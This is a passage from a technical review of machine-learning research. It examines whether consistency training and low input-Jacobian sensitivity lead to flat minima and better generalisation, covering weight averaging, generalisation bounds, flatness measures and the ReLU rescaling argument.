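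The persistent gradients probably come from the randomness of the consistency loss. A network that fits 4,000 labels confidently has almost no cross-entropy gradient on any of them. But the consistency loss uses new random shifts and dropout masks at every step. Even where its average gradient is zero, a single draw gives a nonzero gradient, which a $\lambda$ of 100 magnifies.

The networks' predictions kept changing too. Between epochs 170 and 180, the predicted class changed on 7.1 per cent of test images for the Π model, 6.1 per cent for Mean Teacher and 3.9 per cent for the supervised network. The supervised network changed fewer predictions even though it makes more mistakes, so its mistakes must be more stable. Part of the difference could be that the supervised network was updated fewer times, since one pass through its 4,000 images takes far fewer updates than one through 50,000,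 unless its epochs were lengthened to match.

### Three kinds of ray

To measure flatness, Athiwaratkun and colleagues followed the training and test error along three kinds of line through weight space. In the final version of the paper, they reported these results:

- Along the line through the weights at epochs 170 and 180, the consistency-trained networks were much wider than the supervised one, meaning that the error stayed low over a longer distance.
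- Along random rays, averaged over five directions, the widths were comparable.
- Along adversarial rays, which follow the gradient of the cross-entropy and so the direction in which it rises fastest, the widths were also comparable.

Only the first result supports the flatness explanation, and it is hard to interpret. The consistency-trained networks moved much further between epochs 170 and 180, and both endpoints have low error because they lie on the training path. Unless error rises between them, the low-error region is at least as long as the distance travelled. A method that takes longer steps will therefore appear to have a wider low-error region along its own path. The direction also differs between networks because each follows its own training path.

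Random rays are the fairer test, because the average rise along them depends on the Hessian trace. The first version of the paper reported results more favourable to the theory. Athiwaratkun and colleagues followed random rays to a distance of 80 and described the consistency-trained solutions as "flatter but narrower" than the supervised one, with test error staying almost constant at short distances and then rising more steeply. They saw the same pattern along adversarial rays. The derivation only concerns short distances, where it predicts the flatness they found. But test error is a crude measure at those distances, because it changes only when a prediction changes class. On their conference poster, Athiwaratkun and colleagues still describe the consistency-trained minima as "less sharp", without the qualification about random rays.

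The effect of unlabelled data is harder to reconcile with the theory. When the Π model was trained with 4,000 labelled images and 0, 4,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 46,000 unlabelled ones, each increase in unlabelled data improved test accuracy and made the solution narrower along random rays. At large distances from the solution, the networks trained with more unlabelled data had higher absolute errors, so the narrowing is not just an effect of starting from a lower error. If width along random rays caused the improvement in accuracy, the solutions should have become wider as unlabelled data was added.

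However, the derivation does not cover distances this large. The network has about 3.1 million weights, so a random step of length 80 changes a typical weight by about 0.045. A common initialisation gives the second-layer weights a standard deviation of 0.042, so the noise at the end of the ray is about as large as those initial weights.

### Why the random rays showed so little

Athiwaratkun and colleagues gave several reasons for discounting the results along random and adversarial rays. Many directions in weight space do not change the network's outputs, so they expected random rays to be less informative than lines between solutions, along which the predictions do change. Networks are also known to tolerate random noise, so all three networks should look flat in random directions. As for the adversarial rays, they pointed out that consistency training draws its perturbations from a fixed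 set and does not select them for the damage they cause.

Unresponsive directions can make the rise in loss too small to see at short distances, but they do not explain the missing difference between the networks. If only 1 per cent of directions matter in both networks, the average rise is 100 times smaller in both, so the loss of a network with half the Hessian trace should still rise half as fast. For a trace of 1,000, the halved squared loss would rise by 0.0002 over a distance of 1, and by 0.15 over a distance of 30 if the quadratic approximation still held. The approximation may fail before the rise is easy to see, so estimating the trace directly would have been a better test.

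The explanation for the adversarial rays is more plausible, because random noise can lower the Hessian trace while leaving one direction sharp.

A simpler explanation is that the training did not include the penalty in the derivation. Its only weight noise was dropout, which does not force the Hessian trace to be small. If so, the random-ray result is weak evidence about whether small Gaussian weight noise flattens minima. It is still evidence against using the derivation to explain why the Π model and Mean Teacher worked.

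### From large steps to weight averaging

If training keeps moving between good solutions, their average may be better than any of them. Athiwaratkun and colleagues tested this with weights taken from the second half of training. They averaged randomly chosen sets of these weights, with random proportions $\alpha_i$ that sum to one, and compared the result with the average error of the individual networks:

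$$C = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \text{Err}(w_i) - \text{Err}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i w_i\Big)$$

$C$ was positive for almost every combination in all three kinds of training, so averaging nearly always helped. The gains were larger for the consistency-trained networks, whose weights were further apart.

A quadratic loss shows why distance matters. For two settings of the weights,

$$\frac{L(w_1) + L(w_2)}{2} - L\Big(\frac{w_1 + w_2}{2}\Big) = \frac{1}{8}\,(w_1 - w_2)^\top H\,(w_1 - w_2)$$

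The gain from averaging solutions grows with the square of the distance between them and with the curvature along the line joining them, so it is zero in a perfectly flat direction. On their poster, Athiwaratkun and colleagues suggest that a flat training surface lets the solutions spread far apart, while the test surface is curved enough for their average to have a much lower error.

Izmailov and colleagues had proposed stochastic weight averaging (SWA) earlier in 2018. After an initial run, the learning rate repeatedly jumps up and comes down, and SWA averages the weights from the low point of each cycle. It uses the average only for prediction, so averaging does not affect training. Fast-SWA, the new method in the consistency paper, also includes weights from the rest of the cycle. With 30-epoch cycles and a sample every three epochs, it collects ten sets of weights per cycle instead of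 one.

The extra samples come from higher learning rates, so they are individually worse. Suppose that the weights scatter independently around an optimum, with variance proportional to the learning rate. If SWA averages $n$ samples taken at learning rate $\eta_1$, then adding $m$ samples at a higher rate $\eta_2$ brings the average closer to the optimum when

$$m > n\Big(\frac{\eta_2}{\eta_1} - 2\Big)$$

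When $\eta_2$ is ten times $\eta_1$, reducing the variance takes more than eight extra samples for each original one. Nine reduce it by 9 per cent. The real reduction is probably smaller because weights from nearby epochs are correlated, but fast-SWA also reached low errors in fewer epochs than SWA.

With 4,000 labels and 180 epochs of training, fast-SWA reduced Mean Teacher's error from 11.4 to 10.7 per cent. After 1,200 epochs the error was 9.05 per cent, slightly better than the previous record of 9.22 for this architecture. Those were strong results in 2018, but *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* reports an error of 4.1 per cent for FixMatch, a newer semi-supervised method, with the same number of labels and a different network.

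Averaging finds a better point within the region where training ends up, and it does so without changing the loss function. A Jacobian penalty could at most explain why training ends up in that region, so it does not explain these gains. Averaging also helped when every CIFAR-10 label was available, with the Π model's error falling from 6.8 to 4.7 per cent, though training was also longer. Averaging over a short stretch of training helped much less. With 4,000 labels, a moving average of the Π model's weights that was not used as a teacher reduced the error only from 12.64 to 12.52 per cent.

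Averaging the weights seems to help mostly by cancelling out their movement. For pairs of networks from the same run, it reduced the error by 1.2 ± 0.2 percentage points, about as much as averaging the predictions, which reduced it by 0.9 ± 0.2. The averaged networks were also wider along random and adversarial rays. Moving to the middle of a low-error region increases both width and accuracy, so the improvement in accuracy need not be due to the width.

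### Augmentation on a known manifold

The input half of the theory has better support in a controlled setting. Ghosh and Thiery generated data by using a fixed random network to map ten hidden coordinates to points in 100 dimensions. The data had two classes, each Gaussian in the hidden coordinates, with 10 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in total. Because they knew the manifold, they could keep perturbed points on it by adding noise of standard deviation $\epsilon$ to the hidden coordinates.

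Ghosh and Thiery first varied the quality of the augmentation by restricting the noise to the first $k$ of the ten coordinates. As $k$ fell from 10 to 5, the Π model's test loss rose, as the Jacobian account predicts, because the penalty then does not apply in the directions without noise. The result also supports their advice to use richer augmentations than shifts and rotations, although their data are much simpler than photographs.

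The result also depended on the amount of noise, $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.03$ the consistency loss made no difference to final performance, and with $\epsilon = 1$ the network generalised poorly. Each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every hidden coordinate, so noise with $\epsilon = 1$ is as large as the spread within a class and can move points well into the other class's region without taking them off the manifold.

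The failure at $\epsilon = 0.03$ is consistent with the small-noise theory, in which the strength of the penalty is $\lambda\epsilon^2$. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.3, the value in most of the experiments, to 0.03 weakens the penalty 100-fold. Ghosh and Thiery found that performance hardly changed as $\lambda$ varied over two orders of magnitude, but that much smaller or larger values caused problems with training. The penalty at $\epsilon = 0.03$ may therefore have been too weak. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) addresses the separate question of how far the linear approximation extends in real networks, by perturbing the inputs of image encoders at different scales.

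### The Π model against Mean Teacher

In the same synthetic setting, Mean Teacher reached the same final test loss as the Π model for moving-average rates from 0.9 to 0.995. This agrees with Ghosh and Thiery's proof that the two methods have the same solutions when the learning rate is very small. Ghosh and Thiery suggest that reported advantages of Mean Teacher are due to chance, poor comparisons, or effects that disappear at very small learning rates.

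The 2018 results make the third explanation the most likely. With the same hyperparameters and 4,000 labels, Mean Teacher's error was 11.4 ± 0.3 per cent and the Π model's was 12.6 ± 0.1, a gap too large to put down confidently to chance. If Mean Teacher's advantage came from smoothing out the noise of a finite learning rate, averaging the weights afterwards should reduce that advantage. It did in a larger residual network, where Mean Teacher's error was 6.0 per cent and the Π model's 6.3 before averaging, and 5.1 and 5.0 after averaging with fast-SWA. In the 13-layer network, averaging barely narrowed the gap with 4,000 labels but eliminated it when all the images had labels.

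### Input consistency and measured curvature

Jamoussi and Kountouris measured whether consistency under input perturbations flattens minima in weight space. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs, with and without a consistency penalty. The penalty was the skewed Jensen–Shannon divergence between the network's predictions for an image and for a copy with 2 per cent of the pixels replaced by the image's mean intensity. For small changes in the predictions, this penalty is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the skew parameter. To measure curvature, they computed the loss on a two-dimensional plane through the final weights and took the Hessian within that plane. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

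| Setting | $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ | Trace in the plane | Largest eigenvalue in the plane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | – | 6.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 2.4 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.09 | 4.6 ± 1.5 | 3.0 ± 1.2 |
| $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.09 | 4.7 ± 3.3 | 2.9 ± 1.9 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.25 | 3.5 ± 2.7 | 2.7 ± 1.5 |

The averages are in the predicted order, and the two settings with equal strength have almost equal traces. But the spreads overlap heavily. If they are standard deviations, a standard test comparing no penalty with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives a p-value of about 0.33, so if the penalty had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about one time in three. If the four settings were ordered at random, the unpenalised one would be sharpest and the one with the strongest penalty flattest one time in twelve. Reliably detecting a true difference as large as the measured one would take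 about 20 seeds per setting. Jamoussi and Kountouris acknowledge that the variability between seeds is "non-negligible".

The plane also covers only two directions in a network of about 11 million weights, so it gives a rough estimate of the curvature across all the weights. If ten equally sharp directions dominated the Hessian, trace estimates from two random directions would vary by about 32 per cent even for a single network. The experiment therefore gives weak support for a flattening effect and doesn't settle whether the full Hessian trace fell.

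A clear result would have been valuable, because low input sensitivity does not by itself guarantee a flat minimum. Even if it had shown lower curvature, more confident predictions could have been the cause.

### Penalising weight sensitivity directly

*Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* comes closer to testing the part of the argument about weights. It penalises the effect of the most damaging small change to the weights, and this penalty can be computed on unlabelled images. Kim, Kim and Lee tested it on CIFAR-10, on its own and added to FixMatch, which trains a network to give a heavily altered image the label it confidently predicts for a mildly altered version of the same image. The figures are test errors in per cent.

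| Training | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 63.8 | 22.5 |
| SAM on the labelled images | 63.9 | 20.0 |
| Weight-sensitivity penalty | 61.8 | 15.1 |
| FixMatch | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| FixMatch with the penalty | 5.3 | 3.9 |

With 4,000 labels, the penalty reduced the error by about a third, much more than SAM did. Applying SAM to FixMatch's labelled loss did not help either. Kim, Kim and Lee conclude that flatness at a few labelled images may not reflect flatness over the whole distribution. The penalty's result is fairly good evidence that low weight sensitivity on unlabelled images can improve a network, because the penalty acts on that sensitivity directly. But the method controls the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix rather than the trace, which random weight noise would penalise.

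With 250 labels, the penalty alone hardly helped, while FixMatch reduced the error to 6.3 per cent. When labels are very scarce, most of the benefit seems to come from knowing which changes to an image preserve its class, and little from reducing weight sensitivity.

### Jacobians in self-supervised training

Self-supervised methods train an image encoder without labels, so nothing forces it to distinguish between classes, and a small Jacobian can mean that its output does not reflect useful differences between images. Recent work therefore examines the shape of the Jacobian as well as its size. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) reports that the effective rank of the encoder's Jacobian, roughly the number of independent directions to which it responds, correlates strongly with performance on tasks such as matching attributes to the right objects. Its theory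 uses the same linear approximation as the analysis of consistency training, so the loss again constrains the Jacobian only along the directions in which the augmentation moves the image.

*Beyond Objective Expressivity* (2026) goes further and intervenes on the Jacobian during contrastive training, which pulls matching pairs of inputs, such as an image and its caption, together in the encoder's output. For a random direction $v$, the gain is

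$$r(x, v) = \frac{\|J_x v\|^2}{\|v\|^2}$$

The method penalises gains outside a chosen band, and this improved the match between the two kinds of input. The average gain over random directions is $\|J_x\|_F^2$ divided by the input dimension, so the method keeps the Frobenius norm from becoming too small or too large.

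## Does low sensitivity to inputs go with generalisation?

Shrinking the input Jacobian is useful only if less sensitive networks do better on new images. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. A small Jacobian keeps class boundaries away from the training images, and the paper uses that distance to bound the generalisation gap.

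### From the Jacobian to the margin

The margin of a training image is the radius of the largest ball around it in which the network predicts the right class, $y$. Sokolić and colleagues first define a score for how clearly the output favours that class:

$$o = \min_{j \ne y} \frac{f_y - f_j}{\sqrt 2}$$

(The paper multiplies by $\sqrt 2$ instead of dividing, which makes the score twice as large as the proof allows.) Along the straight line from the image to the nearest boundary point, the score has to fall to zero. It can fall no faster than the spectral norm $\|J_x\|_2$, the Jacobian's largest singular value. So

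$$\text{margin} \ge \frac{o}{\max \|J_x\|_2}$$

where the maximum runs over all points within the margin's distance of the image.

The next step assumes that the images lie on an $s$-dimensional manifold, and that $(C/r)^s$ balls of radius $r$ are enough to cover it, for some constant $C$. Suppose every training image has a margin above $\gamma$, and cover the manifold with balls of radius $\gamma/2$. Two images in the same ball are at most $\gamma$ apart, so a new image gets the same prediction as any training image in its ball. Training error and true error can then differ only because the training images do not fall into the balls and classes in exactly the right proportions. With $k$ classes there are $K = k(2C/\gamma)^s$ combinations of ball and class. With $n$ training images, the gap is at most

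$$\sqrt{\frac{2K \ln 2}{n}}$$

plus a small term that allows for an unlucky sample.

The bound does not depend on the network's depth or number of weights, unlike many earlier ones. But the exponent $s$ makes it very loose. With ten classes and images that vary in 30 independent ways, the bound stays above 100 per cent until there are about 15 billion training images, even if a single ball of radius $\gamma$ could cover all the images. Doubling the Jacobian halves the guaranteed margin, which makes the bound about 33,000 times larger.

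The usual training penalty also doesn't match the bound. It averages the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at the training images, whereas the bound depends on the worst training image and on the Jacobian throughout a ball around it.

Later bounds avoid covering the input space. *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (2019) uses the margin and the Jacobians between layers at each training example. Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2023), in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*, use the average squared Jacobian of the raw scores, which is the geometric complexity from *Why neural networks find simple solutions*. Their bound grows with the square root of this average divided by the margin. In place of a covering number, they assume a Poincaré inequality, which for some constant $\rho$ limits how much any function $u$ can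 vary over the data:

$$\text{Var}(u) \le \rho\; \mathbb{E}\|\nabla u\|^2$$

In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, geometric complexity rose together with the generalisation gap, for both true and random labels. Dividing geometric complexity by the margin removed its growth over training, so much of that growth probably came from the scores getting larger.

### A survey of fully connected networks

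The largest experiment on the question is by Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with widths from 1 to 65,536 units, depths from 2 to 65 layers, and various optimisers, activation functions and initial weights. Some were trained on random labels. To separate generalisation from the ability to fit, they compared only networks that had fitted their training data: 2,160 on CIFAR-10 with perfect training accuracy, and 2,097 on CIFAR-100 with at least 99.9 per cent.

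For each network, Novak and colleagues computed the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the output probabilities and averaged it over the test images, which requires no labels. A smaller norm went with a smaller generalisation gap on both datasets. The same was true in a smaller experiment on other image datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits). The number of weights would have been a poor guide to generalisation, since the best CIFAR-10 network had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one that could fit the data.

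They also compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting. Networks trained on random labels had larger Jacobian norms and larger generalisation gaps than their counterparts trained on true labels. Data augmentation, ReLU units and small batches each reduced both quantities. These comparisons are not yet causal evidence, because a setting can affect each quantity separately. Random labels, for example, force the function to change sharply between similar images and also leave nothing to generalise.

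Sensitivity also varies across input space. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and measured the Jacobian norm along ellipses through input space. On random ellipses, far from any digit, the norm was roughly constant. On ellipses through three training images, it dropped sharply near each image, and it was lower between digits of the same class than between digits of different classes. Confidence could explain part of the drop, but the number of ReLU units switching on or off along the path followed the same pattern and does not depend on the softmax.

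The relationship is weaker at single test points. Derivatives of a probability $q$ scale with $q(1-q)$, so they are as small when the right class has $q = 0.01$ as when it has $q = 0.99$, though the cross-entropy is 4.6 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. A small Jacobian norm can therefore accompany either a confident right answer or a confident wrong one. Novak and colleagues found that most of the points with the very largest norms were misclassified, but some misclassified points had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified points.

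This also affects how to read the main result, because uncertain predictions add far more to the average norm than confident ones. The average therefore partly reflects how many test images the network classifies with low confidence, and that number should predict the error fairly well even if sensitivity has no causal role.

### Convolutional and untrained networks

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, extended the comparison to convolutional networks. They added Gaussian noise to test images and measured sensitivity as the variance of the resulting change in the average raw score. Across popular architectures trained on part of CIFAR-10, the logarithms of sensitivity and test loss had a correlation of 0.97. By assuming that nearly all the loss comes from differences between training runs, they also derived an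 approximate formula in which test loss is proportional to the square root of sensitivity. They call the approximations crude.

The choice of measure is odd, because adding the same amount to every raw score changes the average score but none of the probabilities. The measure probably works because networks with large, volatile scores have a volatile average too. (After the softmax, the probabilities always average $1/k$, so the formula as printed would give exactly zero there. The after-softmax figure below must come from some other calculation, or from rounding errors.)

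In a separate comparison of four VGG and residual architectures with test accuracies of up to 87 per cent, the correlations with test loss were much lower:

| Measure | Before softmax | After softmax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response to noise | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.41 | 0.12 |

Novak and colleagues had found the opposite, that the Jacobian of the raw scores was the worse predictor. The disagreement may arise because they were predicting test accuracy rather than test loss. Multiplying all the raw scores by ten does not change the predicted classes or the test accuracy, but it raises both the sensitivity before the softmax and the loss on misclassified images. Some of the correlation with test loss therefore comes from the scale of the scores.

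Forouzesh and colleagues also found that sensitivity before training predicted the test loss afterwards, but this result is of limited use because it depends on how they initialised the networks. They drew the initial weights from a standard normal distribution, which makes the sensitivity of a fully connected network with $M$ hidden layers of $H$ units proportional to $(H/2)^M$. Widening a network with four hidden layers from 100 to 500 units per layer therefore makes it 625 times more sensitive before training. The usual initialisation schemes remove this dependence on width, and Forouzesh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not work with those schemes. They also warn that sensitivity can't account for noisy labels and that their correlations do not establish causation.

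### Penalising the Jacobian directly

A better test of cause is to reduce the Jacobian during training and see whether accuracy improves. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) added the squared Frobenius norm of the raw-score Jacobian to the training loss. They estimated the norm from random combinations of the outputs, and training took about 1.3 times as long in their simplest setting and at most about twice as long. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, by number of labelled images per class. The last column gives the Jacobian norm on test images after training on the full dataset.

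| Training | 3 | 10 | 30 | All | Norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No regularisation | 15.5 | 20.5 | 26.6 | 76.8 | 115 |
| Weight decay | 14.6 | 20.5 | 26.6 | 77.8 | 29 |
| Dropout | 17.8 | 24.4 | 31.4 | 80.7 | 184 |
| Jacobian penalty | 18.3 | 23.7 | 30.0 | 75.4 | 4 |
| All three | 19.6 | 26.1 | 33.4 | 78.6 | 5 |

With few labels, the penalty improved accuracy by about three percentage points. With the full dataset, it cut the Jacobian norm by a factor of 29 and reduced accuracy by 1.4 points. Dropout gave the best accuracy on the full dataset and also the largest norm. So the training method with the lower Jacobian norm is not reliably the better one, at least when the norm is measured on raw scores. On MNIST, the penalty cut the norm from 33 to 1 but made no clear difference to accuracy with any number of labels.

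Accuracy may have fallen because the penalty was too strong. Hoffman and colleagues chose its weight on MNIST and did not adjust it for CIFAR-10. Sokolić and colleagues, who tuned the weight on validation data in their first experiments, reported gains at every training set size. For a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 60.9 to 66.2 per cent with 2,500 training images, and from 87.4 to 89.0 per cent with 50,000. Their results for residual networks are less direct evidence about the input Jacobian, because there they penalised the derivatives with respect to each layer's input, which takes less compute.

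Their ImageNet results show why a smaller gap between training and test accuracy can be misleading. Without data augmentation, the penalty reduced the gap from 61.5 to 23.8 percentage points, mostly because training accuracy fell by 30 points. Test accuracy rose only from 28.3 to 35.7 per cent. With augmentation, the penalty raised test accuracy by 0.8 points. Augmentation seems to provide most of the same benefit, perhaps because it already discourages sensitivity in the directions that matter.

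The effect on robustness is clearer. Hoffman and colleagues found that the penalty made networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 more resistant to random pixel noise and generally to adversarial perturbations, which an attacker designs to change the prediction. A stronger penalty made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate on clean images. They could typically double the size of the perturbation needed to fool a network before the loss of accuracy became large. In a single preliminary run on ImageNet, the penalty helped against adversarial perturbations but not visibly against random noise.

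Researchers are still refining these penalties. For example, *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises the Jacobian's largest row norm instead of its Frobenius norm. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) cites older work by Novak and colleagues as evidence of a strong correlation between low sensitivity to inputs and generalisation.

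### When insensitivity is a mistake

A constant function has no sensitivity to its inputs and no generalisation gap, since its error is the same on training data and new data. With ten equally common classes, that error is 90 per cent. Novak and colleagues excluded such cases by comparing only networks that fit the training data.

The Poincaré inequality puts a lower bound on a useful classifier's sensitivity to its inputs. If two equally common classes have outputs 0 and 1, the output has variance $\tfrac14$. For inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution, $\rho = 1$, so the average squared gradient must be at least $\tfrac14$. But the inequality fails if the classes form separate clusters. As Munn and colleagues point out, a function can then be flat on each cluster and change only in the empty space between them. This function has a zero Jacobian at every data point and makes no mistakes.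 It is the ideal solution for consistency training under the cluster assumption.

Some classes differ by only a small change in the input. If two images of different classes are a distance $d$ apart, and the network assigns each its correct class with certainty, the Jacobian's spectral norm must reach at least $\sqrt 2/d$ somewhere between them. The average norm over the data can still be low if the steep part lies where there are no data. But a penalty on the norm can also push the network towards the wrong feature.

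A function that is less sensitive to its inputs can make more errors on new data from the same source. Suppose the label is $\pm 1$, and a small mark in the image, with value $\pm 0.05$, always has the same sign as the label. The background, with value $\pm 1$, agrees with the label in 90 per cent of images. In a training set of ten images, there is a 35 per cent chance that the background agrees every time. If it does, the linear function with the smallest Jacobian that fits the data exactly has a weight of 0.05 on the mark and 1.00 on the background. Its squared Jacobian norm is about 1, and it misclassifies 10 per cent of new images. The linear function that uses only the mark also fits the data exactly. It has a squared norm of 400 and makes no errors on new images.

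The feature-weighted penalty of Pal and colleagues would not prevent this, because it relies on correlations with the label, and both features are perfectly correlated with the label in this training set. Novak and colleagues limit their claim to tasks such as image recognition, where small changes to the input rarely alter the right answer, and give weather forecasting as a possible exception.

### Scale and direction

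The confidence effect also weakens the evidence from one of Sokolić and colleagues' experiments. They trained networks of two to five layers on 5,000 MNIST images. The deeper and wider networks generalised better, and their largest Jacobian norm over the training set was smaller. But they measured the Jacobian of the probabilities, and the deeper networks' scores were close to their maximum, where the softmax makes derivatives small anyway. On the test set, the largest norm rose with depth. The margin bound avoids this problem because its ball extends to the class boundary, where extra confidence makes the function steeper.

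If the outputs are raw scores, multiplying the score $o$ by ten also multiplies the Jacobian by ten, so their ratio stays the same. That makes the ratio a better basis for comparing networks than either Jacobian norm alone.

The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian also includes sensitivity to input changes that point off the data manifold. That sensitivity affects robustness to noise but not clean accuracy, which may be why Hoffman and colleagues found large gains in robustness and small ones in accuracy.

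Two papers from 2026 also examine how sensitivity varies with direction. *Neural Expansion* examined the Jacobian of a CIFAR-10 network's last hidden layer and found that only 10 to 15 of its singular values were clearly above zero. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* gives conditions under which depth produces this pattern. *Neural Expansion* also measured how far one can move from an image in a given direction before the predicted class changes. During training on MNIST, the average distance grew by about two thirds, but the distance in the most sensitive directions shrank. The average correlated with test accuracy at 0.99 over ten epochs, but this is weak evidence because most quantities that rise steadily during training would also correlate with test accuracy.

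Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, show that direction can matter when size does not. Near an image $x$, approximate the network by the linear function $J_x x + b$. Let $g$ be the difference between the Jacobian rows for the right class and a wrong one, and $\beta$ the difference between their offsets. The distance to the boundary is

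$$\frac{g \cdot x + \beta}{\|g\|}$$

Walker and colleagues require $|\beta|/\|g\|$ to be at most $\lambda$, which rules out the constant function. The distance is then at most $\|x\| + \lambda$, and it reaches this bound only if $g$ points along $x$. Changing the length of $g$ does not affect the first part of the distance.

In a small transformer trained on modular addition, a related measure of alignment between the Jacobian and the input rose as the network began to generalise. The task has no data manifold, and adding 1 to either number always changes the answer. On a subset of MNIST, however, more data augmentation led to less alignment, so alignment isn't a general measure of quality. Walker and colleagues restrict their account to data too sparse to reveal a manifold.

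### The claim that survives

Among networks that fit the same training data, those less sensitive to small changes in natural images tend to have lower test error, provided that such changes rarely alter an image's class. The comparison should account for the scale of the networks' output scores and ideally measure sensitivity only along the data manifold. When labels are scarce, explicitly penalising sensitivity improves accuracy, which is some evidence that the link is causal. With plentiful data and augmentation, the gains are small or absent.

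Even with few labels, low sensitivity at the labelled images does not account for most of the benefit of consistency training. Sokolić and colleagues' penalty reduced the CIFAR-10 error by about a seventh with 2,500 labelled images, whereas the Π model nearly halved it with 2,000 in Tarvainen and Valpola's experiments. The comparison is rough because the networks differ. The Π model's use of unlabelled images and realistic shifts and flips probably explains much of its larger improvement.

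## What "flat" means, and the rescaling objection

Researchers measure flatness in several ways, and which of two networks is flatter can depend on the measure. The table lists eight measures, and a small value means flat for all of them, including relative flatness, despite its name. $L$ is the training loss, $H$ its Hessian and $F$ the Fisher matrix. Rescaling means multiplying the weights of one ReLU layer by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing those of the next layer by $\alpha$, which does not change the network's function.

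| Measure | Definition | Unchanged by rescaling? | What it ignores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hessian trace | $\text{tr}\, H$ | No | How curvature varies between directions |
| Largest eigenvalue | $\kappa_{\max}$ | No | Every direction except the sharpest |
| Worst-case rise | Largest rise in $L$ within distance $\rho$ | No | Typical directions |
| Average rise | Mean rise in $L$ under Gaussian weight noise | No | A few very sharp directions |
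| Adaptive sharpness | Rise in $L$ under noise proportional to each weight | Yes | Weights equal to zero |
| Fisher–Rao norm, squared | $w^\top F w$ | Yes | In plain ReLU networks, everything except the outputs on the data |
| Relative flatness | $\sum_{s,t} (w_s \cdot w_t)\, \text{tr}\, H_{st}$ | Yes, for whole layers | All layers but one |
| Soft rank | $\text{tr}\,[H(H + \lambda I)^{-1}]$ | Only as $\lambda \to 0$ | How far a curvature exceeds $\lambda$ |

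### The four newer measures

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) analyses adaptive sharpness. If the noise on each weight has standard deviation $\rho |w_i|$, the average rise in loss near a minimum is $\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\sum_i w_i^2 H_{ii}$. Rescaling that doubles a weight also divides the curvature along that weight by four, so $w_i^2 H_{ii}$ stays the same. The worst-case version uses the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries $|w_i||w_j|H_{ij}$.

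*Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (Liang, Poggio and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Fisher–Rao norm. In a ReLU network with $D$ layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every weight by $1+\epsilon$ multiplies the output by $(1+\epsilon)^D$, so $w \cdot \nabla_w f = D f$. For squared loss, with labels that scatter around the output with variance 1, the squared norm is therefore $D^2\, \mathbb{E}[f^2]$. It depends only on the function, but all networks of the same depth that interpolate the same labels have the same norm on the training data, so the norm can distinguish them only when computed on other data.

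Petzka, Kamp and colleagues define relative flatness for a single layer in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020). Let $W$ be the layer's weight matrix, with rows $w_s$, let $\phi$ be the vector of $m$ features it receives, and let $H_{st}$ be the block of the Hessian for rows $s$ and $t$. Relative flatness is $\sum_{s,t} \langle w_s, w_t \rangle \operatorname{Tr}(H_{st})$. As with the first layer and the input, changing the features has the same effect as changing the weights: $W(\phi + A\phi) = (W + WA)\phi$ for any matrix $A$. If $A$ is a random rotation or reflection multiplied by a small number $\delta$, the loss rises on average by $\tfrac{\delta^2}{2m}$ times the relative flatness. This describes the error on nearby feature vectors only if they have the same label as the training example, which Petzka and colleagues explicitly assume.

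In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) argue for measuring flatness by the soft rank of the Hessian. Each eigenvalue $\kappa$ adds $\kappa/(\kappa+\lambda)$ to the soft rank, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient, so the soft rank roughly counts the directions whose curvature is well above $\lambda$. They show that, with many training examples, the expected generalisation gap is close to the soft rank divided by the number of examples. Their result requires the network to be calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, and its errors to be uncorrelated with its derivatives.

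### The argument of Dinh and colleagues

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, argue as follows:

1. For any $\alpha > 0$, $\text{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\, \text{ReLU}(z)$.
2. Multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ therefore gives the same output for every input.
3. This divides the curvatures along the first layer's weights by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies those along the second layer's by $\alpha^2$.
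4. At a minimum where the Hessian is not zero, at least one of these curvatures is positive. A suitable $\alpha$ makes it, and with it the trace and the largest eigenvalue, as large as we like.
5. The test error stays the same because the function does.

Every hidden unit can have its own $\alpha$, which allows even more rescalings. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the set of all weight settings connected by these rescalings a scale orbit.

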